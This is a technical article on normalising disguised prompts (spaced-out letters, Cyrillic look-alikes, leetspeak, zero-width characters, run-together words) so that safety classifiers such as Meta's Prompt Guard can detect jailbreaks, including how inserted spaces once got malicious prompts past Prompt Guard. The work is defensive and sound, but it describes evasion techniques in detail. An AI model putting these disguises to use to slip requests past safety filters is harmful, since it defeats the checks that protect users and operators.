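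The penalty for removing spaces doesn't suit fully spaced text. To recover "cheap pills online" from 16 separate letters, the segmenter has to remove 13 spaces, which lowers the score from −12.1 to −51.1. If every letter were as common in the word table as "s", leaving them all separate would score −52.2, which is almost the same. Since "a" and "i" are much more common than "s", the separate letters would probably score higher. It therefore makes sense to join runs of single letters first, without a penalty, and apply the penalty only to the remaining text.

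### How Meta repaired Prompt Guard

In July 2024, Aman Priyanshu of the security company Robust Intelligence showed that inserted spaces could get malicious prompts past Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed*.

The first repair was a preprocessing function. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, the documentation for a tool that runs the classifier on many texts in parallel, describes the function as a hotfix that works by "removing spaces that break apart larger tokens". It runs by default. The documentation gives the purpose of the function but not its individual steps. One procedure that fits the description is:

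1. Copy the text without its spaces, recording where each character stood in the original.
2. Run the tokeniser on the copy.
3. Write out the tokens in order, putting a space before a token only if the original had one there.

For "che ap pil ls onl ine", step 1 gives "cheappillsonline". Suppose the tokeniser divides this into "cheap", "pills" and "online". The original has spaces before "pills" and "online", so step 3 restores those two and gives "cheap pills online". The other three spaces disappear because no token begins at those points. The same phrase with a space between every letter gives the same result. If the input were "cheappillsonline", with no spaces, it would come out unchanged because the procedure never adds a space that wasn't there.

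In this procedure, the tokeniser acts as a word segmenter. Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, examined the tokeniser of the later Prompt Guard 2. Each piece in its vocabulary has a log probability, and the tokeniser picks the sequence of pieces with the highest total. It does this with the Viterbi algorithm, a form of the dynamic programming that word segmenters use. The first Prompt Guard is built on the same base model as the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, so its tokeniser probably chooses pieces in the same way.

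A tokeniser's vocabulary differs mainly in containing pieces of words as well as whole words. Chester's output shows "completely" as "complete" and "ly". The procedure could therefore turn "c o m p l e t e l y" into "complete ly", which is still much easier to classify than ten separate letters.

Prompt Guard processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so the tool cuts longer texts into segments and uses the highest score among them. Fully spaced text takes up about one token per letter, so a segment holds only about 100 words. The program should therefore join the letters before it cuts up the prompt. Otherwise, a harmful request is more likely to be split between two segments, and each half may look harmless.

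Meta introduced Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025 as part of a set of security tools for AI agents described in *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). It moves the repair into the tokeniser, which Meta modified for this purpose. Chester found that the tokeniser removes all spaces before dividing the text into tokens, so "hi there this is a test" becomes "hitherethisisatest". "Cheap pills online" therefore produces the same tokens whether the spaces are correct, missing, or scattered through the words. The old preprocessing function is no longer needed because it changes only the spaces, which the new tokeniser ignores.

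However, the tokeniser sometimes gets ordinary text wrong. In one of Chester's examples, the correctly typed words "in any" become "ina" and "ny". Such errors probably do less harm here than they would in a separate repair step. If Meta trained the classifier with the same tokeniser, as seems likely, the training text contained the same kind of errors. A repair step added in front of a finished classifier can produce text unlike anything the classifier was trained on.

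In the new version, Meta also reduced the labels to "benign" and "malicious", dropping a separate "injection" label that it had found too broad to be useful. It added training data, including attacks from its own testing of earlier versions, and changed the training objective to reduce false positives on unfamiliar text. Meta recommends that developers switch to the new version, which it describes as a drop-in replacement.

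On Meta's private English test set, the share of jailbreaks detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. Meta credits the new training objective for this increase and gives no separate figure for the tokeniser, so it is unclear how much the change in spacing contributed. Chester still found malicious prompts that the new version labelled safe.

### Harmless text that joining can damage

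Plenty of ordinary text contains single characters in a row. The examples below assume a program that joins runs of three or more, accepts punctuation as a separator, and splits the result by single-word frequency:

| Kind of text | As written | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Initials | the W.H.O. report | the who report |
| Spelled-out name | Thea, spelled T H E A | Thea, spelled the a |
| Table row | 3 5 7 9 | 3579 |
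| Mathematics | a + b + c | abc |
| Code | for i, j, k in points | for ijk in points |
| Letter-spaced heading from a PDF | T H E S E A | these a |

The heading is a special case because its letters do need joining. Designers often spread out the letters of a title, and software that extracts text from a PDF can turn the gaps into spaces. The segmenter makes the mistake here, and a second candidate would include the right answer. In the mathematical example, by contrast, the repair changes a sum into what looks like a product.

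Most of these errors would make little difference to a safety classifier, since "the who report" looks no more harmful than the original. They matter much more if the target model answers the repaired text instead of the original prompt. For example, a user who asks for help with the line of code would get an answer about a variable called "ijk".

A longer minimum run prevents much of the damage. Requiring at least five characters would spare every example in the table except the heading, but it would miss a single short word, such as "g a s" in an otherwise normal sentence. A compromise is to join runs of three or four only when the prompt also contains a longer one, because someone who spaces out a whole request will almost certainly produce long runs.

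M-Arjun's pattern treats digits like letters, so it would merge the cells of the table row. Ignoring digits entirely would break up "c h 3 a p", where the "3" stands for an "e". Requiring most characters in a run to be letters handles both cases.

The program can also check the result after joining letters. A row of answers such as "Y N N Y Y N" becomes "ynnyyn", which contains no recognisable words and gets a very low score per letter, so the program can put the spaces back. This check won't catch errors such as "who" or "these a", because they consist of real words. Code is easier to protect by exempting it from the repair.

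In *textguard*, detection of split-up words is off by default, in keeping with its policy that any change that loses information should be optional. This is sensible for a general-purpose tool, which may have to process spreadsheets and source code, but a chat service that receives mostly prose has more reason to turn detection on.

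## Reversing letter substitutions before or during the split

A segmenter looks words up by their exact spelling, so a single wrong character can make the lookup fail. Norvig's table contains "pills" but not "p1lls", with the digit one, so the segmenter treats "p1lls" as an unknown string and gives it a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, compared with about 10⁻⁵ for "pills".

Letter substitutions can also cause the segmenter to put word boundaries in the wrong place. Norvig's segmenter treats an unknown string as ten times less probable for each letter it contains, so it cuts a four-letter word off the end if that word makes up more than one in 10,000 words. Because "line" makes up about one in 3,700, the segmenter splits "0nline", typed with a zero, into "0n line", and the classifier doesn't receive "online". In "ch3app1lls", no listed word at either end is common enough to cut off, so the segmenter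 returns all ten characters unchanged and the classifier doesn't receive "pills".

Symbols can disappear altogether. WordSegment deletes punctuation before it splits, so "p!lls" becomes "plls", with no sign of where the missing letter was.

The right repair depends on whether the letter was replaced by a styled version of itself, a similar-looking letter from another alphabet, or a digit or symbol.

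### Styled versions of the same letter

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes many versions of the Latin alphabet, such as full-width letters that match the width of Chinese characters and the bold and script letters used in mathematics. A person can easily read "ｃｈｅａｐ", but it has no characters in common with the "cheap" in a word list.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines standard ways to remove such differences. Most filters need the form called NFKC, which replaces each styled character with its plain equivalent. It turns full-width and bold letters into ordinary ones and separates joined letters such as "ﬁ" into "fi". Most programming languages have a built-in function for it.

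NFKC also removes some differences that carry meaning. It changes "i⁹" to "i9" and "10⁹", a billion, to "109". An earlier draft, *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2020), warns about this problem in mathematical notation, and the Unicode Consortium considers NFKC most appropriate for restricted uses such as identifiers. The problem matters less for a safety classifier than for a calculator, because changing an exponent to an ordinary digit rarely affects whether a request is harmful.

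### Look-alikes from other alphabets

NFKC does not convert the Cyrillic "а" to Latin, because it is a separate letter and not a styled Latin "a". Correcting "cheаp" when it is spelled with a Cyrillic "а" therefore requires a table of look-alike letters.

The Unicode Consortium publishes the best-known table as part of *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). It links each character to a prototype, which is the character that represents everything similar to it. The line for the Cyrillic "с" begins:

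```
0441 ; 0063 ; MA
```

The first number identifies the Cyrillic letter and the second identifies the Latin "c". The "MA" is left over from an older format.

The table's purpose is to test whether people could mistake one string for another. To do this, a program converts each string to a "skeleton":

1. Separate accents from their letters.
2. Delete invisible characters.
3. Replace every character with its prototype.
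4. Separate accents again, in case step 3 introduced any.

Text with right-to-left scripts first needs rearranging into the order it appears on screen. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical, as with "paypal" and a version with two Cyrillic letters.

A segmenter can use this test directly by storing the skeleton of every word in its list and looking up each stretch of the input by its skeleton instead of its spelling. When a stretch has the same skeleton as "cheap", the segmenter outputs "cheap".

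Outputting the skeleton itself would be a mistake. The table maps capital "I" to lower-case "l", which looks the same in many fonts, so "I visited India" would become "l visited lndia". The Unicode Consortium states that the mappings "should definitely not be used" to normalise identifiers. Converting the text to lower case first avoids this particular error, because "I" becomes "i".

The table also conflicts with NFKC on some characters. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo lists 16 styled versions of "I", seven styled zeros, seven styled ones and the old-fashioned long "ſ". The table treats "ſ" as an "f" because of its shape, while NFKC treats it as an "s" because of its meaning, so "Teſt" becomes "teft" under the table and "test" under NFKC. Running NFKC first resolves all 31 conflicts, because it replaces these characters before the program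 consults the table. It also makes most of the table unnecessary. Paultendo's version, which omits the entries that NFKC already handles and adds eight, has 613 entries, compared with about 6,565 in the original.

#### How large the table should be

Shill and Nandi's *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compares a table of 47 pairs with the 1,861 entries in Unicode's file that map to basic Latin characters. It uses two text collections, RAID and DetectRL, both built to test detectors of machine-written text.

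| Collection | Entries in table | Substituted characters reversed | Undisguised texts altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 47 | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| RAID | 1,861 | 99.9% | 15.3% |
| DetectRL | 47 | 61.8% | 0.8% |
| DetectRL | 1,861 | 98.0% | 2.0% |

The small table looks best on RAID because its 47 pairs cover the characters that RAID's disguises use. DetectRL is a better test of how the table handles unforeseen substitutions, and the table missed more than a third of them there.

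The large table made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more human-written text, whereas the small one had no such effect. Detectors of machine-written text depend on fine details of wording and spelling, so a safety classifier may well be less affected. Even so, an operator could reasonably start with a small table and add characters as they appear in real prompts.

A suitable table can greatly improve detection. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a table of look-alikes with Unicode normalisation and removal of invisible characters. The detector's success rate on machine-written text with look-alike letters rose from 11.05% to 96.98%. The detector performed best when text was cleaned only during use. Cleaning the training data as well reduced overall detection from 96.6% to 94.5%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. In a sample of the training data, cleaning had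 turned 35.4% of the texts into duplicates of their undisguised originals, so the detector no longer learned from those disguises.

### Digits and symbols

Leetspeak needs a different approach because its substitutions are ambiguous. The "1" stands for "i" in "p1lls", "l" in "app1e", and the number one in "1 pill". Unicode's table always maps "1" to "l", so the skeleton of "app1e" matches "apple", but "p1lls" becomes "pllls" and matches nothing. The table can't recover "cheap" from "ch3ap" either, because "3" doesn't look much like "e".

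The simplest design replaces the characters first and then segments the result. If the program changes every "3" to "e" and every "1" to "i", "ch3app1lls" becomes "cheappills", which the segmenter splits into "cheap pills". This design is quick to write and easy to inspect, and it works well for substitutions with only one plausible reading.

Replacing every instance of a digit with the same letter fails when that digit stands for different letters in the same string. "App1ep1e" should become "apple pie", but changing every "1" to "i" gives "appiepie", and changing every "1" to "l" gives "appleple". The program could try every combination and segment each one, but a string with ten ambiguous characters, each with three possible readings, has 59,049 combinations.

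### Searching over letters and boundaries together

The second design chooses letters during segmentation, when the segmenter can check them against its word list. In "app1ep1e", the segmenter can read the first "1" as "l" and the second as "i" because "apple" and "pie" are common words, while "appie" and "ple" are not.

This needs a score that combines two things: how common a word is, and how likely someone is to have typed it in the observed way. The noisy-channel model provides one. It treats the typed text as an intended text that passed through a process that altered some of its characters. For possible words W and typed text T, Bayes' rule gives:

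```
P(W | T) = P(W) × P(T | W) / P(T)
```

P(T) is the same for every W, so the program can ignore it and look for the words with the highest P(W) × P(T | W). The first factor is the familiar product of word probabilities. For substitutions alone, the second is a product over characters:

```
P(T | W) = P(t1 | w1) × P(t2 | w2) × ... × P(tn | wn)
```

Here, t1 is the first typed character and w1 is the first intended letter. The dynamic programme from the segmenter needs only one extra term, the log probability of the spelling:

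```
best(n) = 0
best(i) = the largest value of  log P(w) + log P(s[i..j] | w) + best(j)
          for j from i+1 to min(i+L, n)
          and every word w that s[i..j] could stand for
```

For the example "ch3app1lls", suppose for illustration that a writer types "3" for "e" once in 100 times, and "1" for "i" and "1" for "l" at the same rate. Each substitution then lowers the score by 2, using base-10 logarithms. An unaltered letter has a probability just under 1, which the example rounds to 1, so it doesn't change the score.

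The program starts at the end of the string, as before. When it reaches "p1lls", it has three main options:

- Reading "1" as "i" gives "pills", with a score of −4.9 − 2 = −6.9.
- Reading "1" as "l" gives "pllls", an unknown string, with a score of −16.0 − 2 = −18.0.
- Keeping the digit leaves the unknown string "p1lls", which scores −16.0.

It also considers "p" followed by "ills", but "ills" is surely a rarer word than "pills", and the separate "p" lowers the score further. The program therefore stores "pills". At the start of the string, "ch3ap" can stand for "cheap", which scores −4.0 − 2 = −6.0. Adding the stored score gives −12.9 for the whole string:

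| Reading | Word score | Spelling score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap pills | −8.9 | −4.0 | −12.9 |
| ch3app1lls, left whole | −21.0 | 0 | −21.0 |
| cheap p1lls | −20.0 | −2.0 | −22.0 |
| cheap pllls | −20.0 | −4.0 | −24.0 |

"Cheap pills" is about 130 million times as probable as the unchanged string, even after paying for two substitutions.

A prefix tree stores words that begin alike on a shared path, so the program can avoid a slow check of the entire word list for every stretch of text. After "p", the typed "1" could stand for "i" or "l", since English words begin with both "pi" and "pl". The next typed letter is "l", which extends "pi" to "pil", as in "pills". No ordinary English word begins with "pll", so the program drops that path. Most wrong readings end like this after a few characters, so the program never has to list all 59,049 combinations.

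The output can also include several candidates, as in ordinary segmentation, which is useful when two readings are both real words. For example, "F1at" could be "flat" or the car maker "Fiat", and word frequency alone is weak evidence for choosing between them.

### Earlier uses in spam and comment filters

The joint search dates back to the email spam of the early 2000s. Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, built a system that changed "gre4t pr1ces" to "great prices" before a spam filter read it. Their model treated the typed characters as a visible sequence produced by a hidden one, the letters of the intended words.

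Lee and Ng arranged 45,475 dictionary words in a prefix tree. At each step, their model could move to the next letter of a word, stay on the same letter to account for an inserted character, or skip a letter that the writer had left out. After the last letter of a word, it returned to the top of the tree, so the search also determined the word boundaries. It restored "u n iversi t y d i pl0 m a" to "university diploma" by replacing the zero with an "o" and removing the extra spaces.

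The researchers learned the substitution probabilities from only 160 lines of spam, which they matched to the intended text by hand. These lines didn't contain every possible substitution, so the model estimated the probabilities of unseen ones from features such as whether two characters looked alike in Arial or sounded alike. On 606 new lines of spam, the model recovered 796 of 849 disguised words (93.8%). It recovered 90.9% of the words with substituted characters.

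Visual and phonetic similarity contributed little. The model recovered 86.7% when its only feature for comparing characters was whether they were identical, and 93.1% with an added feature for the kind of character a spammer was likely to insert. The remaining features together added 0.7 percentage points. The dictionary presumably ruled out most wrong letters, which suggests that a modern filter can work with fairly rough substitution weights.

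Speed was the main obstacle. The first version processed about 10 characters per second, and beam search raised this to 240, so a 1,000-character email would still have taken about four seconds. A 2006 presentation published by Virus Bulletin described the method as accurate but too slow for company mail servers. Lee, Jeong and Choi later reduced the model's size in *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* by grouping states that produced characters with the same probabilities. A search limited to substitutions and word boundaries needs much less computation than the original because it doesn't have to check every position for inserted or missing letters.

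Lee and Ng also tested whether a filter could skip the decoding and treat any disguise as a sign of spam. A simple classifier that counted features such as unknown words and symbols inside words classified about 70% of lines correctly, where guessing would score 50%. Comparing two hidden Markov models, one for disguised text and one for ordinary text, raised this to 84%. Ordinary emails contained too many misspellings, odd web addresses and emoticons for either method to be reliable.

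A narrower approach comes from comment moderation. In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) searched comments for approximate matches to a short list of insults and restored the normal spelling of any match. They then passed the corrected comments to Perspective, the commercial classifier in the HateCheck tests.

The researchers made 1,000 disguised versions of each of 24 toxic comments at two levels of severity. At the higher level, Perspective's average toxicity score fell to around 0.5 or below for 22 of the 24 comments, though nearly all the originals had scored close to 1. After the repair, the average was within 0.03 of the original score for 20 comments, and the largest remaining drop was 0.26. The extra step nearly doubled the processing time.

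This was a favourable test because the list of insults came from the same 24 comments. A short list also works better for insults than for harmful requests. A dangerous question may consist entirely of ordinary words that do not belong on such a list, so the filter has to restore the whole sentence.

### Harmless text that substitution can damage

Digits usually represent numbers, but the joint search can misread them as letters if the word table contains only letters. In "buy 3 pills", it treats the "3" as an unknown string with a score of −12.0. Reading it as the letter "e" scores about −5.3, after penalties of 2 for the substitution and about 3.3 for the word, assuming that "e" is as common in the table as "s". The program would therefore output "buy e pills". Lee and Ng's system made a similar error when it deleted an interest rate of "3.50%" from a spam message.

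Giving numbers their own probability fixes this. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, "3" scores −3 and stays unchanged. Common mixtures such as "mp3" also need their own entries, because most three-letter strings appear in Norvig's table and the program can probably find a listed "word" for almost any short code.

Longer codes can match real words by accident. If "5" can stand for "s" with the same penalty as the other substitutions, the part number "P1115" can be read as "pills", with the three ones as "i", "l" and "l". This reading scores −12.9, made up of −4.9 for the word and −8 for the four substitutions. The unchanged code scores −16.0, so the program would choose "pills" by a factor of more than 1,000.

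Raising the penalty for each substitution from 2 to 3 corrects this. The score for "pills" falls to −16.9, so the part number is left unchanged, while "ch3app1lls" still becomes "cheap pills", which is favored by a factor of more than a million. Requiring at least half of the characters to be letters would also protect "P1115", but not a password such as "k1llerwhale", which would become "killer whale". That repair is correct, since the password's owner did mean those words, but the classifier then receives the word "killer" when the user may only have pasted in a settings file.

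The penalty for a substitution can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Lee and Ng's model of ordinary email gave a much lower probability to typing "1" for "i" than their model of disguised email did. A filter could similarly penalize substitutions more in a prompt with normal spelling, and less once it has found several clearly disguised words.

Each substitution added to the table makes accidental matches more likely. If "i", "l" and "s" each have one stand-in, there are 16 ways to type "pills", including the normal spelling. With three stand-ins each, there are 256. Every other word that a classifier associates with harm gains spellings in the same way, so more serial numbers, usernames and abbreviations will match one by accident.

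Tables of look-alikes create a separate problem for other languages. Shill and Nandi's small table converts all three letters of the Russian word "сор" (litter) to Latin, producing "cop". It only partly converts "река" (river) because it has no entry for the Cyrillic "к", and neither a Russian nor an English classifier is likely to have seen the resulting mixture of alphabets. Such tables can also alter Greek letters in scientific text, turning "α particles" into "a particles".

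The program can avoid much of this damage by converting only words that mix alphabets. The Unicode Consortium defines a test that checks whether a single writing system includes all the characters in a string. "Cheаp" with one Cyrillic letter fails the test and should be converted, while "сор" and "река" pass and stay unchanged. The test doesn't detect leetspeak, because digits belong to every writing system.

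Some disguised words also pass. "Scope" can be written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, as "ѕсоре", so nothing inside the word reveals the substitution. The neighbouring words can help, because a Cyrillic word is more suspicious in an English sentence than in a Russian one. It could still be a quotation or a name, so the filter would do better to add the Latin reading as another candidate than to replace the word.

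## Deciding which text to normalise and what the classifier receives

Each repair changes the next one's input, so a filter that combines several repairs has to run them in a suitable order. It also has to leave some parts of a prompt unchanged, and to keep the information in the original text when it uses the repaired version. These choices largely determine how many harmless prompts the filter flags by mistake.

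### The order of the repairs

A workable order is to remove invisible characters, replace look-alike letters, rejoin spaced letters, reverse digit and symbol substitutions, split run-together words, and then classify the result. The table shows how these steps change one harmless prompt, which contains a Cyrillic "а" and a zero-width space, marked ‹zw›.

| Step | Text afterwards |
|---|---|
| As typed | Find me c h 3 а p p 1 l‹zw› l s at https://shop.example/a1b2 for 30 days |
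| Set aside the address and the number | Find me c h 3 а p p 1 l‹zw› l s at ADDRESS for NUMBER days |
| Remove invisible characters | Find me c h 3 а p p 1 l l s at ADDRESS for NUMBER days |
| Replace look-alikes | Find me c h 3 a p p 1 l l s at ADDRESS for NUMBER days |
| Rejoin letters | Find me ch3app1lls at ADDRESS for NUMBER days |
| Reverse substitutions and split | Find me cheap pills at ADDRESS for NUMBER days |
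| Put back what was set aside | Find me cheap pills at https://shop.example/a1b2 for 30 days |

Invisible characters are removed first because they interfere with the joining rule. Here, the zero-width space turns the first "l" into a two-character piece, so the rule would stop there and produce "ch3аpp1", leaving the last three letters separate.

Look-alike letters are converted before spaced letters are joined, because a joining rule that searches for Latin letters would stop at the Cyrillic "а". But a filter that converts look-alikes only in words with mixed alphabets would leave this "а" unchanged, because it would treat a single Cyrillic letter between two spaces as a wholly Cyrillic word. The alphabet check therefore has to treat a run of single characters as one word.

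The normaliser must rejoin separated letters before it converts digits to letters, because the right conversion depends on the neighbouring characters. A "3" on its own is most likely a number, but in "ch3ap" it probably stands for "e". A single search over possible letters and word boundaries can then convert the digits and split the text into words.

Some steps can run in either order. Mady and colleagues replace look-alike characters before they remove invisible ones, which works because their table converts one character at a time. The order matters once a step examines whole words.

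NFKC, which replaces styled letters with plain ones, should run before the look-alike table, but paultendo found in *confusable detection without nfkc* that almost no real system combines the two. The language Rust uses a milder form of normalisation, and the web framework Django uses none. NFKC also turns special wide spaces into ordinary ones, so the program should record gap widths first.

Classification comes last because, as in security software generally, a check can miss what the input becomes if the input is changed afterwards. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a program that should only accept files in a folder called "/safe_dir/". The program checks that the requested path begins with that name and then simplifies the path. "/safe_dir/../" passes the check, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the path simplifies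 to "/", which is outside the permitted folder.

An older security report from the Unicode Consortium describes the same mistake with words. A gateway that looks for "delete" lets "deXlete" through, where X is a meaningless character, and a later program silently removes the X. A language model creates this risk without a later program, because it can often recognise the word with the X still in it.

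MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice. Mady and colleagues' repair is safe in this respect, since a second run changes nothing. Joining and splitting don't have that guarantee, because a segmenter can output several single letters in a row, and a second pass would join them again.

### Text to set aside first

Web addresses, email addresses, code and numbers follow their own spelling rules, and repairs designed for prose can corrupt them. The substitution search might read "a1b2" as letters, and the segmenter might put a space in the middle of an address. Górski and colleagues protect addresses, emails and numbers in the repair step before their Polish classifier. A simple way to do this is to replace each protected item with a placeholder, as in the table, and restore it at the end.

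The program should protect a number that stands between ordinary words, such as "30", but leave digits inside a run of single characters, such as the "3" in "c h 3 a p", for the later steps.

An attacker can hide text in any content that the filter exempts from normalisation. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a set of tests for systems that give retrieved web pages to a language model, reports that normalisation can miss look-alike letters inside code blocks. Anyone can put code-block markers around an English sentence, so the exemption should depend on the contents as well as the markers. If the contents are mostly English words, or turn into English words when the program repairs a copy, the filter should treat the block as prose.

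The classifier should still receive the protected items as typed. For a web address, it could also receive a list of the words in the domain label. For example, "cheappillsonline.example" would stay intact in the prompt, and a separate line would contain "cheap pills online".

### Repairing only suspicious text

Most prompts need no repair, so the program should look for signs of a disguise and change only the affected stretch of text, or span. Each sign can start a different repair:

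- An invisible character, or a word that mixes alphabets, starts the character repairs.
- A run of three or more single characters starts the joining rule.
- A digit or symbol inside a word starts the substitution search.
- A string that is missing from the word list starts the segmenter.

The last rule stops the program from segmenting any word in the list, which protects "nowhere" and "atone" from bad splits. For unlisted strings, the program can compare the best split with the unsplit text and accept the split only if it is clearly better. A long string of common words such as "cheappillsonline" easily passes that test, but a serial number should not.

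These signs are quick to check, but each is specific to one kind of disguise. A more general test measures how efficiently a tokeniser represents the text.

### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan call their test CPT-Filtering, where CPT stands for characters per token:

```
CPT(text) = number of characters / number of tokens
flag the text if CPT(text) < threshold
```

Disguised text tends to have fewer characters per token (CPT) because tokenisers cut it into more pieces. For example, shifting each letter of one English passage lowered its CPT from 4.8 to 2.1, below the threshold of 2.92 for that tokeniser.

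The researchers collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets. They disguised each one in five ways: a letter-shifting cipher, leetspeak, reversed text, Base64, and binary code. This produced about 120,000 prompts, including the originals. They then found the best threshold for each of four tokenisers:

| Tokeniser | Threshold | Accuracy on reversed text | Accuracy on each other disguise | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged (estimate) |
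|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1.2% |

The paper does not give the values in the last column, but they can be inferred from its accuracy figures. For each tokeniser, accuracy is the same on four very different disguises, probably because the filter caught practically all the disguised prompts and its errors were ordinary prompts that fell below the threshold. Each comparison has equal numbers of ordinary and disguised prompts, so an overall error rate of 0.4% would mean that the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the ordinary ones.

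That would be 4,000 to 12,000 wrongly flagged prompts in every million, which is too many to block. That number is acceptable for a trigger, because the program only tries to repair those prompts. The test also adds almost no computation, since the system has to tokenise the prompt anyway. The main alternative, perplexity, measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. It requires running a model, and on its own it separated the two groups less clearly.

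Zychlinski and Kainan did not test spaced letters or run-together words. A rough count suggests how these would score, assuming that each common word or fragment has its own token:

| Text | Characters | Likely tokens | CPT | Below the thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap pills online | 18 | 3 | 6.0 | No |
| c h e a p p i l l s o n l i n e | 31 | 16 | 1.9 | Yes |
| che ap pil ls onl ine | 21 | 6 | 3.5 | No |
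| cheappillsonline | 16 | 4 | 4.0 | No |
| ch3ap pills online | 18 | 5 | 3.6 | No |

Fully spaced text should be easy to catch because nearly every token is one letter and the space before it, which keeps the CPT close to 2. Run-together text will probably pass, because tokenisers have tokens for many common words without a leading space. A tokeniser would have to cut "cheappillsonline" into at least six pieces before the CPT fell below all four thresholds. The filter is therefore a poor trigger for word segmentation, so the search for unlisted strings has to trigger it instead.

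The good results on leetspeak come from tests in which the researchers replaced every instance of nine common letters, which breaks up nearly every word. Changing one letter in a sentence leaves most of the tokens intact, so the fifth row does not contradict those results.

Ordinary text around a disguised phrase raises the average in the same way. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore propose calculating CPT over a sliding window, first for tokens 1 to 5, then 2 to 6, and so on through the prompt. They found the filter works on texts as short as about three tokens. They illustrate the window with a Base64 string inside normal text but give no error rate for it.

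A short window will produce more false alarms. The end of the harmless sentence "I like tea, so I do." probably becomes the five tokens ",", " so", " I", " do" and ".", with a CPT of 2.0. A 500-token prompt has 496 windows, so one or two low scores mean little. Requiring several low-scoring windows in a row would reduce false alarms, as would a lower threshold for windows than for whole prompts. The thresholds also need adjusting for languages such as Chinese and Arabic.

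The CPT can also show whether a repair worked. Joining the spaced letters in the table and splitting the result into words raises the CPT from 1.9 to 6.0, while a failed repair would probably leave it low.

### Three ways to use the repaired text

The simplest choice is to give the classifier only the repaired text. *NormDetect* (2026), a detector for machine-written web pages, works this way. Its language models never process look-alike or invisible characters, and each document needs only one round of scoring. The weakness is that any repair error also reaches the classifier, which doesn't have the original text to compare. If the segmenter turns "atone" into "at one", the classifier receives only "at one".

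Another option is to classify both versions and keep the higher score. If c(x) is the classifier's harm score for the text x, and r(x) is the repaired text, then:

```
final score = the larger of c(x) and c(r(x))
```

With this rule, a bad repair cannot remove a flag that the classifier would raise on the original text. It can only add flags, some of which will be false positives. The second classification adds little computation if the program runs it only when a repair has changed the text.

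Some filters check more than two versions of the text. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audit their own filter for models that use outside tools. The filter's rule engine checks every pattern against the original text, a normalised version, a version with repeated characters compressed, and a lower-case version.

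The third approach uses disagreement between the two scores as a warning sign. It comes from work on images, where tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) simplifies the picture and compares the classifier's predictions before and after. The predictions for an ordinary picture should hardly change, so a large difference suggests that somebody has tampered with it. The equivalent for text is:

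```
disagreement = |c(x) − c(r(x))|
flag the text if disagreement > T
```

The image version adds up the differences across all the classifier's labels. With only the labels "harmful" and "harmless", that total is twice the difference in the harm score, so only the cut-off T changes.

The invented scores below show how the three methods differ. The classifier flags a text at 0.7 or above, and T is 0.4.

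| Prompt | Original | Repaired | Repaired only | Higher score | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, disguised | 0.20 | 0.90 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Harmful, plainly worded | 0.90 | 0.90 | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| Harmful, damaged by the repair | 0.80 | 0.30 | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Harmful, partly repaired | 0.15 | 0.60 | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Harmless, oddly spelled | 0.75 | 0.10 | Pass | Flag | Flag |

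Disagreement between the two scores can't be the only signal, because it misses every plainly worded harmful request. It is more useful alongside the higher score, especially when the repair raises the score, as in the fourth row. The filter could send such a prompt to a stronger classifier instead of blocking it immediately.

A fall in the score is harder to interpret. The program can barely distinguish the third row from the fifth, although only one of the prompts is harmful. Trusting the repair would clear the harmless prompt, but it would also give people a reason to look for wordings that the repair damages. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) similarly warns that relying only on the simplified version of an image may create new openings for attackers.

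Comparing a classifier's scores on the original and repaired text can miss some attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, recommends combining several ways of simplifying an image, since each catches different changes. It also notes that an attacker with full knowledge of these methods may still evade the check. If no repair can reverse a disguise, both versions get low scores and the comparison doesn't flag the text.

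The best choice may depend on how certain each repair is. In tests by Shill and Nandi, one detector of machine-written text wrongly flagged 98.5% of human-written texts containing zero-width characters. Cleaning the texts first reduced this to 1.0%. Taking the higher of the original and cleaned scores would lose that benefit, because the original's high score would still count. The cleaning was also reliable. It restored 97% of the documents exactly, and the rest differed only because NFKC had altered characters already in the source.

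For an English-language service, it makes sense to remove invisible characters before any classification. Splitting words and turning digits back into letters involve much more guesswork, so the classifier should receive those results as an additional version of the text.

### Why the target model should get the original

One reasonable argument for sending the repaired text to the target model too is that the classifier would then approve exactly the text that the model processes. MITRE's corrected example, in which the program simplifies the path, checks it and returns the simplified version, follows the same principle.

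Unlike simplifying a file path, restoring a prompt often has no single correct answer. A repair could change what the user is asking about, such as a misspelling, a password or a word puzzle. The Unicode Consortium similarly describes the output of its look-alike comparison as "not intended for display" and compares it to a hashcode, which programs use internally to compare data.

Repairing the target model's input could also help people whose disguised requests get past the classifier, because disguises sometimes make a model's answers worse and clean text would remove that disadvantage. The target model should therefore normally receive the user's original text. Since the model can act on that text, the classifier should check both the original and the repaired version.

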